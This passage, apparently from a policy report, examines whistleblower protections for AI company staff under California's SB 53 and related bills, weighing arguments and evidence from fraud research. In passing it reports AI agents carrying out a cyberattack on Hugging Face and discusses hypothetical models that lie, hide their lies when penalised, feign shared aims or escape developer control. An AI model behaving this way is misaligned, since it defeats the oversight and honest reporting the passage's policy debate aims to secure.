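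A covered employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack would have had a better case. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk. The actual damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. But the legal question would be what the employee had reasonable cause to fear beforehand. An employee who expected only the damage that occurred would not have met the threshold, but one who feared that the agents would reach a hospital network or a power company might have.

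Many decisions about the law are still open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of them. The level of detail will affect how much an ordinary employee can report. The California Department of Technology invited public comments until June 2026 for a review of which models and developers the act should cover, and must make recommendations by January 2027 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A change to the definition of "frontier developer" would also change whose staff have the second tier of protection, but the review doesn't cover the definitions of "covered employee" or "catastrophic risk". Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

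From January 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures. This will be the first official count, but it need not include an engineer who reported under section 1102.5 that a company had broken its framework, or anyone who used an internal channel or went to a federal agency. A low number would therefore not necessarily mean that few people had spoken up.

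## Why do people who disagree about AI risk support the same protections?

Supporters of whistleblower protections for AI staff include people who think AI could cause human extinction and people who expect it to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. In June 2024 Jacob Hilton, who signed the "right to warn" letter, hoped that open-source developers and researchers who study fairness in AI would back it, as well as people worried about catastrophe. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Hilton wrote that the issues were not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm". Platformer, however, expected readers to interpret the letter according to their existing views. People who already feared AI would find welcome evidence in it, and sceptics would find one more warning without proof.

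A person can support a law that protects whistleblowers without believing any particular warning. Hilton was therefore closer to the truth about the law, though Platformer's prediction was reasonable for a letter full of warnings.

### Two opponents over SB 1047

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, was a prominent critic of SB 1047, while Daniel Kokotajlo had urged Governor Newsom to sign it. About two weeks after the veto, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) together, and wrote in it that they still disagreed about the bill.

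Ball and Kokotajlo were both deeply uncertain about how fast AI would improve, and both complained that the public knew too little to decide what to do about it. The leading companies rarely published their most advanced research any more. Ball and Kokotajlo thought that a misinformed public might pass clueless laws, or might do nothing when a law was needed. Better information helps prevent both the first mistake, which a critic of SB 1047 would naturally worry about, and the second, which would worry a supporter.

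Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures. Under the first three, companies would announce when a model reached a major new capability, and would publish the goals and principles they train models to follow and their reasons for believing their models are safe. The fourth was whistleblower protection. They judged that SB 1047's whistleblower clauses had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal", and suggested using them as the starting point for a new law.

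Those clauses covered more people than SB 53's do, so one of SB 1047's best-known critics had endorsed broader protections than Newsom later signed.

The two men discussed the article on an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, and described the AI companies very differently. Kokotajlo did not trust the companies' judgement because he thought that people racing to beat their competitors talk themselves into whatever conclusion suits them, and so would systematically underestimate the risks. Ball thought the companies were "pretty responsible actors" and that people in AI safety were obsessed with OpenAI, but he added that his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not settle the policy. Someone who trusts a company today can still want a way to find out if that trust was a mistake.

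### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

A year later Kokotajlo reached a similar agreement with people whose view of AI was even further from his own. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, after which progress speeds up enormously. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform society slowly, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology.

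Larsen and Kapoor both attended a workshop in July 2025 where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who also attended, then brought the two groups of authors together and drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

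The essay has only one sentence on whistleblowers, which says that protections "should be strengthened". It appears in a list of measures that includes independent audits and legal protection for outside researchers. The essay does not specify who should be able to report, about what or to whom, so its commitment is much vaguer than Ball and Kokotajlo's endorsement of a particular bill.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already listed whistleblower protections in *AI as Normal Technology* among measures "that would help regardless of the future of AI", and had hoped that people with very different beliefs could agree on them. Their support was therefore not a concession made to reach agreement.

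The two groups' agreement about secrecy matters more for whistleblowers than that one sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect this to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow this process. But both groups wrote that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that the public needs to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

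SB 53 does little to protect a covered employee who reveals that their company has secretly automated its research. Unless the company has broken the law, the employee is protected only with reasonable cause to believe that this created a specific and substantial danger of one of the listed harms, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the law protects a report to the government but not one to the public.

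### Other supporters, and some opponents

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against SB 1047. Brice (2024) calls the campaign a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. Yet Bullock and Arnold report that Casado, like Ball, reacted favourably to SB 53, though they do not quote him. They were writing in June 2025, when the bill contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, so his approval may not have extended to the transparency duties that Scott Wiener added in July.

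Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Bullock and Arnold note that Obernolte also led a proposal for federal law to override state AI laws. These positions are compatible, since a legislator can want one national rule instead of fifty. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing its own protections, AI staff in California might have less protection than they do now.

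Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two organisations wrote to the Senate in support of the federal bill. The signatories included Encode and Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, as well as the National Consumers League and the National Employment Law Project, which usually work on consumer and worker issues. The groups said insiders had revealed, for example, data on harm to young people and the release of powerful models without proper safeguards.

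Party politics may explain some of this broad support. The Institute for Law & AI notes that people used to see whistleblower laws as a Democratic, pro-labour cause. Conservatives have since become more suspicious of large technology companies, and the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements gave them a specific grievance about a company's power over its staff, which people can share without having any opinion about superintelligence.

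The public's views are harder to know, because no published poll seems to have asked directly about protections for AI staff. The nearest is a September 2020 Marist poll, in which 81% of likely voters wanted stronger laws for employees who report corporate fraud to be a priority, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll. Its *Marist Survey Results* reports a sample that included 723 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. More importantly, the poll asked about fraud, which is already illegal. A voter who wants to protect someone who reports fraud might feel differently about an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

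Businesses have been less enthusiastic. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found letters in a legislative file from opponents who "strongly objected" to the early drafts of SB 53. Three trade groups objected even to the narrower version. Anthropic supported the bill, but most of the agreement is among commentators, campaigners and some politicians. Companies have more to lose because they would have to defend themselves against retaliation claims.

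### The argument from concealment

People who expect concealment think that AI companies will have strong reasons to hide serious dangers. Their argument for protecting whistleblowers goes roughly like this:

1. A frontier company will probably discover a serious danger in its models before anyone outside does.
2. The company will have strong reasons to hide the danger or play it down.
3. Some of the employees who know would tell the government if the law protected them, but not otherwise.
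4. The government could use what they told it to reduce the danger.

Therefore, protecting these employees makes it less likely that a serious danger will stay hidden until it is too late.

The second premise does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo imagined a company that relies on an AI model for most of its research and discovers that the model is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would mean falling behind. Someone suggests penalising the model for every lie the company has caught and carrying on once no more lies turn up. This might make the model honest, or it might teach it to hide its lies better. Kokotajlo did not want a few people with an enormous conflict of interest to make that decision in private. Even if they were all sincere, they could still choose the option that lets them continue.

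CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, challenges the third premise. It questions why the former OpenAI employees were so worried, since smart people will always find something else to do, and suggests they should simply speak up. Some of Kokotajlo's acquaintances similarly told him in 2024 to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and criticise the company anyway, because it would never dare to sue. But being legally in the clear mattered a lot to Kokotajlo, partly because he feared a lawsuit and partly because he wanted to be someone who obeys the law. He believed that many others would take concerns to the government if this were allowed, but not if it were forbidden. This is only his impression of his colleagues, though he had unusually good reason to think about the question.

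A small increase in each person's willingness to report can greatly increase the chance that someone does. Suppose that *n* people know a secret, and that each would report it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 20 people know and each would report with probability 2%, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If the law raises each person's probability to 10%, that chance rises to 88%, and the company can no longer count on everyone staying silent, even though most employees still would.

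These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how much SB 53 changes the real ones, but they show how much the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know. If only three people know and each is 10% likely to report, the chance that at least one of them does is 27%. Each would have to be about 50% likely to report to bring that chance back to 88%.

Whistleblower protections could make some secrets easier to keep, because a company that worries about whistleblowers has another reason to share information with fewer employees. Ball had the impression that AI companies were dividing information into ever smaller compartments, and Kokotajlo agreed. Companies can have innocent reasons for doing this, such as fear of spies. Ball warned that rules often worsen the problem they were meant to fix in some important way, but he was less worried in this case because the companies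 were becoming more secretive anyway.

SB 53's limit to covered employees also weakens the effect. Suppose only five of the 20 people who know are covered, so the law raises each one's chance of reporting to 10% and leaves the other fifteen at 2% each. The chance of at least one report is then 56% instead of 88%.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They hear the same rumours and see what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a relaxed atmosphere, in which each of the 20 would report with probability 20%, or a frightened one, in which nobody would. Each person's overall probability of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that anyone reports falls from 88% to 49%. One well-publicised firing could greatly reduce the chance of a report by frightening everyone at once. People might also stay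 quiet because they assume that someone else will report.

A small circle makes this worse, because leaders tend to share their most sensitive plans with colleagues they trust, who may be the least likely to report them. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked whether whistleblower protections might encourage a company to get rid of likely whistleblowers in advance. Kokotajlo thought this entirely possible and called the protections "definitely not a total solution".

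Ball described his support as a statistical bet. He guessed that only about 250 people at the frontier companies really matter, and he bet that many of them have high integrity and are too valuable to lose. If all 250 knew a secret and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. But the worst secrets would probably reach far fewer people, and Ball's bet would then depend on the integrity of those few.

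### The argument from routine oversight

People who want routine oversight would like AI companies to face the same kinds of checks as other industries, without assuming catastrophe or bad faith. They can argue as follows:

1. AI companies have legal duties and have made public promises about safety.
2. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping them, but its employees can.
3. Protecting those employees helps to enforce the duties and promises, and legislators don't have to set a technical standard for safe AI first.
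4. If a company has done nothing wrong, the protections cost it little.

Therefore, the protections are worth having even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

Whistleblower protections fit the approach to policy in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no solid basis, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also want governments to avoid restricting people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so on these grounds. A ban on retaliation restricts an employer's freedom to fire people, but people can accept the reason for it without believing in superintelligence.

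Kokotajlo also argues for holding companies "to their own word", which he told Labenz was a separate matter from the great technical decisions. His example was the early release of GPT-4 in India, which he said had violated a safety procedure the companies had set up themselves. He accepted that the model wasn't dangerous and that nobody was hurt, but it bothered him that they had broken the procedure and told no one. Ball agreed, but said that plans go out of date very quickly in AI, so he would let a company depart from its published plan as long as it explained why.

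The third premise holds when a company breaks its published commitments. If an engineer reports that the company skipped a test, an investigator only has to compare the company's framework with what it did. The premise is weaker when the reported danger breaks no law. A judge must then decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger", and there is no agreed standard for what makes a model dangerous. Judges in railroad cases can at least draw on long experience of what makes a railroad dangerous. The argument from routine oversight is therefore strongest for SB 53's transparency duties and section 1102.5, which together protect anyone who reports that a company broke its framework. It gives weaker support to the new protection for covered employees.

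Bullock and Arnold defend the fourth premise by pointing out that the federal bill would not delay a product or prescribe any safety practice, and that a company could comply simply by not retaliating. SB 53 requires somewhat more, but its notices and anonymous channels are small expenses for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The larger cost comes when a company wants to fire someone for a good reason. SB 53's rules of proof favour the employee, so some managers will keep a poor performer who has recently made a report rather than risk a lawsuit. A careful company with good records can manage this, so calling the cost "little" seems about right.

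### What if nobody can act on the warning?

The fourth premise of the argument from concealment is its weakest. An employee may take a great risk to reach a government office that does not understand the report or has no power to act on it.

Mowshowitz wanted a regulator that could take information in confidence and act on it if the company's own procedure failed. Kokotajlo similarly imagined that an employee worried about the dishonest model could describe the problem to government experts, who might reply that it was fine or tell the company that the risk was unacceptable. California offers such an employee only the attorney general's hotline. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis acknowledges that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without help from insiders. That is a good reason to protect insiders, but officials who need an insider to explain the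 danger may also struggle to tell whether the insider is right.

A warning to the state can have some effect even without a new regulator. If a company has broken the law, the attorney general can already investigate and sue. If the conduct is legal, the warning can still prompt a hearing or a new law, and a company that knows the state is watching may fix the problem.

But acting on a whistleblower's report takes months. In Kokotajlo's example, the company might give the model more control over its research within days, and it is far from clear that any California official could stop it in time. The protections are therefore least useful in the emergency that people who expect concealment fear most. They are still useful to people who want routine oversight, because an investigation into a skipped test is useful even a year later.

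Both groups behind Asterisk's essay want governments to build technical expertise. Ball was more doubtful about giving the job to the state. He expected officials to keep AI from saying anything offensive while neglecting the serious risks. He preferred private organisations that evaluate models, and hoped they would develop as insurance once did for merchant shipping. Kokotajlo agreed that governments had botched many things, and said he favoured a government body only for lack of a better option. Private evaluators might well understand a warning faster than the attorney general's office would, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes a warning to them.

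### Would people inside the company speak less freely?

Joshua Achiam objected to the "right to warn" letter, arguing that product teams would shut safety researchers out of sensitive meetings. His objection should worry people on both sides of the AI risk debate, because a company whose staff distrust each other will probably make worse products and miss dangers.

The objection is weaker against SB 53, which does not protect leaks to the public. California managers have also worked under section 1102.5 since 1984.

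Still, employees would probably be somewhat less candid with each other. Kokotajlo recalled many conversations in OpenAI's cafeteria about whether the company's training methods might produce a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. Some colleagues took the worry very seriously, and others dismissed it as silly. Those conversations were useful because people could say what they thought. A researcher who feared that a careless remark could end up in a complaint to the attorney general might avoid the subject.

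Fear of punishment also makes people less candid, though, and it does so without any whistleblower law. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and became concerned about what he saw. He worried that if he went to the board he might lose his access to the model, "or worse", and he later complained that OpenAI had given testers no guidance on how to raise a concern. If people like Labenz can speak up safely, a company may hear more bad news from its staff, and hear it earlier. (SB 53 would probably not have helped Labenz himself, since it leaves out outside testers.)

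Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger at an AI company. It probably depends on how often employees report concerns outside the company. If managers deal with concerns, employees will rarely need to report them externally, and their colleagues will have little reason to fear that they will. At a company that ignores its safety staff, external reports will be more common and meetings more guarded, but people there probably weren't speaking very candidly to begin with.

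### False alarms

Most worrying test results are not the start of a catastrophe, so a law that encourages reports will encourage some mistaken ones. Suppose safety teams see 1,000 worrying results in a year, and 10 of them point to a real danger. If employees report half of the real dangers and 2% of the harmless results, the government receives five sound warnings and about 20 false alarms. About four out of five reports are wrong, even though the employees are very good at telling real dangers from harmless results.

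Suppose a whistleblower law produces five warnings of serious danger and 20 false alarms. Someone who expects companies to conceal dangers would readily accept 20 wasted investigations for a chance of preventing five disasters. A sceptic may think there are no serious dangers to report, in which case the government gets only the 20 false alarms. The sceptic can reasonably support the law only if false alarms cause little expense or disruption.

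Confidentiality keeps the harm from false alarms fairly small. A mistaken call to the hotline takes some of an official's time and may cost the company some legal fees, whereas a mistaken newspaper story could damage the company badly before anyone had checked it. This helps explain why Ball insisted on private reports to the government, and why Kokotajlo agreed. Expertise would help too, since an official who understood AI could dismiss many false alarms in an afternoon. Without that expertise, officials who have looked into 20 false alarms may not take the next call very seriously.

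Legislators can also exclude the least certain reports. Bullock and Arnold think that the federal bill, which requires a "substantial and specific danger", would probably not protect someone who reported fears of highly speculative future harm. SB 53 uses almost the same words. This should reassure sceptics, but it is a loss for people who expect concealment, because some of the dangers they fear most are hard to specify in advance. The employee in Kokotajlo's example might know only that the company had stopped catching its model in lies, and that there were two possible explanations. That is a good reason to ask an expert, but it may not be enough to win a retaliation case.

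### Where the agreement ends

The two arguments have the same conclusion and share some premises, but not all of them.

| Premise | Those who expect concealment | Those who want routine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Employees know things that outsiders can't check | Accept | Accept |
| Fear of punishment keeps some of them quiet | Accept | Accept |
| Companies will try to hide serious dangers | Accept | Do not need it |
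| AI may soon be able to cause a catastrophe | Accept | Doubt it, or do not need it |
| The protections cost an honest company little | Welcome, but do not need it | Need it |

The last row shows where support is most likely to break down. If the protections had serious drawbacks, for instance because employees used them to hold on to jobs they deserved to lose, people who want routine oversight would have good reason to cut them back. People who expect concealment would accept much greater drawbacks, and more risk to company secrets in return for covering more people. The two groups may therefore disagree about the details of future bills on trade secrets, rewards and disclosure to the press.

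They also disagree about how much else is needed. For Narayanan and Kapoor, whistleblower protections are one of many sensible measures that would strengthen society against AI's ordinary harms. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose far more drastic measures. In 2026 his non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*, and Kokotajlo said that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". With that much transparency, outsiders could check most of a company's work themselves and would depend much less on whistleblowers.

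Narayanan and Kapoor do not think compromise will work on questions like this. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but they argue it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. They would cautiously encourage competition and open models, whose weights anyone can download, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

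A confirmed warning would expose this disagreement. Suppose a safety evaluator tells the attorney general that a model gives novices expert help with biological weapons, and that the company is about to release the model's weights. Kokotajlo would presumably want the state to stop the release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real, but they argue that the defences that work against any bioterrorist, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against one who uses AI. They might ask the state to focus on those defences. Both sides would want the law to protect the evaluator's job, though they could disagree at length about what the attorney general should do with the report.

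## Does insider reporting uncover what other checks miss?

Both arguments for protecting AI whistleblowers assume that employees can reveal problems that other checks miss. Nobody has measured how often they do so at AI companies. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, which is common enough for researchers to count and leaves lawsuits, fines and accounts they can study.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

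Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call whistleblower protections "extremely effective". They write that in other industries these protections bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article that credited nearly 40% of discoveries to tips from employees. The numbers come from a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*.

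The examiners described 2,410 cases from 114 countries. Tips first revealed 39.1% of them, and internal audits 16.5%. But only about half of the tips came from employees, and many of the others came from customers and vendors. The proportions had changed little by the latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026).

| | 2016 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 2,410 | 2,402 |
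| Cases discovered through a tip | 39.1% | 43% |
| Cases discovered through internal audit | 16.5% | 15% |
| Share of tips that came from employees | 51.5% | 55% |
| Cases discovered through an employee's tip | about 20% | about 24% |

The last row multiplies the share of cases discovered through a tip by the share of tips from employees. It may be somewhat too low, because 14% of tips in each survey were anonymous and some of those probably came from employees. If all of them did, employees would account for 26% of cases in 2016 and 30% in 2026. Either way, employees discovered more of these frauds than internal auditors did, but by a much smaller margin than 40% to 16.5%.

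The survey also can't show that whistleblower protections are effective, because ACFE counted tips without asking which ones depended on legal protection. A customer in one country and an accountant in another could both send a tip, whether or not any law protected them.

The ACFE survey also cannot show what share of all fraud comes to light through tips, because it cannot include frauds that nobody discovered. For the 2026 edition, ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated in the previous 21 months or so, and accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Even when a tip came first, an audit might have found the same fraud a few months later.

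The biggest difference from AI is that ACFE studies occupational fraud, in which the victim is the employer. If an employee is approving fake invoices and keeping the money, the employer usually wants to know. An engineer who warns that the company is about to release a dangerous model is objecting to the company's own decision, and its leaders may not want to hear it.

In ACFE's 2016 survey, only 7.4% of whistleblowers went first to law enforcement or a regulator, but 20.4% did when the fraudster was an executive or in upper management. This is some reason to think external channels matter more when the wrongdoer is senior.

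The survey also found that tips revealed 47.3% of the frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without one. Hotlines probably don't account for all of this difference. About three-quarters of the organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with about a quarter of the smaller ones, and a larger organisation has more people who might notice a fraud and report it.

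### Who exposes fraud by the company itself?

A closer comparison is fraud by a company against its investors or the government. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had exposed each one. The published version covers 216 cases that led to shareholder class action lawsuits.

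In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14%, and the SEC 6%. Employees' share in the published version is slightly lower. Employees exposed more frauds than either the auditors or the SEC, whose job was to look for them, but about four out of five frauds came to light in some other way.

This is fairly good evidence that insider reporting adds something to official checks, but not that it could replace them. The official checks also improved during the period. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The act changed many things at once, and the sample ends only two years later, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

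Like ACFE, Dyck and his colleagues could study only the frauds that someone had exposed. Their sample omits any fraud that employees knew about but kept quiet about and that nobody else found. If there were many such frauds, employees' potential contribution could be much larger than 19%, but the data don't show how many there were.

Insiders may also be useful once regulators suspect something. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that regulators began enforcement proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Insiders could plausibly save investigators time by telling them which documents to ask for. However, whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward when the evidence is already strong, and regulators would move quickly in those cases anyway.

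### Do companies with more internal reports have fewer lawsuits?

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which sells the reporting systems.

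Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. If more reports mainly reflected more problems, as a manager might assume, those companies should have faced more lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which describes an earlier draft of the paper, links a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower total settlements. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one.

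Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. This is plausible, but good management could also explain both results. A company that treats its staff well may get more reports because people trust the system, and fewer lawsuits because it does less wrong. The researchers controlled for many differences between companies, but nobody can fully measure how decent and competent managers are. They also found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, as one would expect if good management explained the results.

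A company therefore can't expect 20% lower settlements just by installing a hotline. But the study gives managers good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, and some reason to worry if a large company receives none.

More than half of the reports were about human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% were about accounting, which was the reason Congress required public companies to have these systems. If AI companies' channels work in the same way, most reports may have nothing to do with dangerous models, and the public would learn very little about safety from a count of all reports.

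### Do cash rewards deter fraud?

A law that encourages whistleblowing might prevent misconduct as well as reveal it, because managers who expect an employee to report them have more reason to behave. Prevention is hard to measure, because a rise in known frauds after a new law could come from more fraud or from more reporting.

The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, has attracted the most research. A whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful case can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

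Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, found that American companies became significantly less likely to commit financial reporting fraud after the programme began. They controlled for other regulation, but before-and-after comparisons are always open to doubt, and this programme began soon after a financial crisis, when investors, auditors and regulators all had reasons to be more careful.

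*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses a better comparison. The new rewards applied to all public companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious group of companies without them. But some states already had False Claims Acts that could reward people for reporting accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The new programme changed less for employees of those companies because they could already earn a reward.

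If rewards deter fraud, Dodd-Frank should have reduced it more at the companies that no state law had covered. Berger and Lee found that Dodd-Frank reduced fraud at those companies by 12% to 22% relative to the companies already covered. A crisis or a stricter SEC would have affected both groups, so neither can easily explain the difference.

This is the strongest evidence that whistleblower programmes can change how companies behave, but it assumes that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. State pension funds do not choose their investments at random, and the companies they avoided may have differed in ways that affected fraud trends. The study also tests cash rewards in a system that already banned retaliation. SB 53 bans retaliation but offers no reward, so Berger and Lee's estimate can't be applied to it directly.

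Being reported may also deter a company from further misconduct. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used government records of employee complaints and found that, for at least two years afterwards, the accused companies misreported their finances less than similar companies did. Part of this improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, which often doesn't last.

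Rewards also seem to affect who comes forward. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Health care employees can often qualify because their companies do a lot of business with the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and fraud there may be easier for staff to recognise. But the gap is large, and the researchers found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

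Money may matter less to people with a strong moral motive. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond if their company were defrauding the government. They concluded that when misconduct seriously offends people, a reward may be unnecessary or may even discourage them from reporting. Money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor. The employees were predicting their response to an imaginary case, and may have overestimated their own courage. Still, an AI employee who fears a disaster is probably closer to the morally motivated group, and may need protection from ruin more than any reward legislators might add to AI bills.

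### How often do employers retaliate, and who wins?

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees publicly known to have exposed major frauds at large companies had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The figure leaves out employees who stayed anonymous, who were probably less likely to suffer.

Surveys of ordinary workers give much lower rates. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*, 21% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, though some may have blamed the report for a bad appraisal they would have received anyway. Most workplace reports are about much smaller matters than a fraud that leads to a class action, so both figures can be roughly right. An AI employee who reports a rude manager probably faces a risk near the lower figure, while one who tries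 to stop a major product launch probably faces a risk closer to the higher one.

Legal protection may help whistleblowers. Van Loo writes in *A Public Calling for Private Employees* that whistleblowers have their careers "routinely ruined" where protection is weak but do better in the few areas where it is strong. Those areas may also have stronger regulators, and an employer that expects an inspection has other reasons to be careful.

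Strong wording in a law does not guarantee that employees will win. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, an investigation by OSHA, and 6.5% of those who appealed won at the next. Some of the strongest claims may have been settled, and some of the losing claims surely deserved to lose. But Moberly found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

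These results are a warning for SB 53 because its rules of proof, which favour the employee, are very similar to those in Sarbanes-Oxley. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules did not help employees whose claims failed for other reasons, such as when officials decided that the act did not cover what they had reported. Employees suing under SB 53 can go straight to court, which may treat them better, but they could still lose if a judge decides that the danger was not "specific and substantial" or that they were not covered employees.

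### What carries over to AI?

The fraud research applies best to an employee who reports that an AI company broke a promise or misled the public. If a company falsely claims to have tested a model for biological weapons risks, the test records should be missing, and an investigator should be able to compare emails about the deadline with the company's published statement, much as an auditor checks invoices. AI employees, like employees elsewhere, will probably sometimes reveal such misconduct before anyone else does.

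ACFE's evidence on fraud applies much less well to a report that a model is dangerous. Its examiners were describing frauds that had already happened, with an identified culprit and usually a known loss. An evaluator who warns that a model could help someone make a weapon is making a prediction. Competent colleagues may disagree with it, there may be no culprit, and if the company delays the release, people may never find out whether the evaluator was right.

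This also makes it harder to learn whether AI whistleblowing works. Researchers can count how many fraud tips led to a conviction or a settlement, but not how many disasters didn't happen. Berger and Lee needed data on many companies to detect a 12% to 22% fall in fraud, and there are too few frontier developers to distinguish a change of that size from chance.

Deterrence might also work differently for AI companies than for accounting fraud. Someone who falsifies accounts generally knows it and can stop, but an AI executive may sincerely believe that a model is safe, as Kokotajlo feared, and so not expect employees to have anything to report. Worse, a company could avoid creating reportable evidence by testing its models less. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, which limits this temptation, but a vague framework leaves them some room to do so.

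Rewards are particularly hard to transfer to AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers from the money it collects from companies that broke the law. If a company builds a dangerous model without breaking the law, there is no fine from which to pay a reward.

Tips can also come late. In ACFE's 2026 survey, the typical fraud discovered through a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with a median of seven months for frauds caught by automated transaction monitoring. The difference may be partly because monitoring detects simpler schemes. A company may recover some of the money it loses during a year of undetected fraud, but an AI company can release several new models in a year, and it can't take back any model weights it has published.

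AI employees may also have more to lose than the people in these studies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They add that many AI workers are not US citizens and could lose their visas along with their jobs. High pay can make a lawsuit worth bringing, and savings can help someone get through a dismissal, so the effect of high pay on reporting is uncertain. Employees who lose their visas may have to leave the country within months, which puts them in a much weaker position even if they have a good claim.

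## What has happened to AI staff who raised concerns since the law took effect?

In the first ten months after SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect, OpenAI fired at least four people who worked on safety. All four dispute the company's reasons, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the dismissals. Several other safety researchers resigned from AI companies and published warnings when they left.

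### What companies promise staff who report internally

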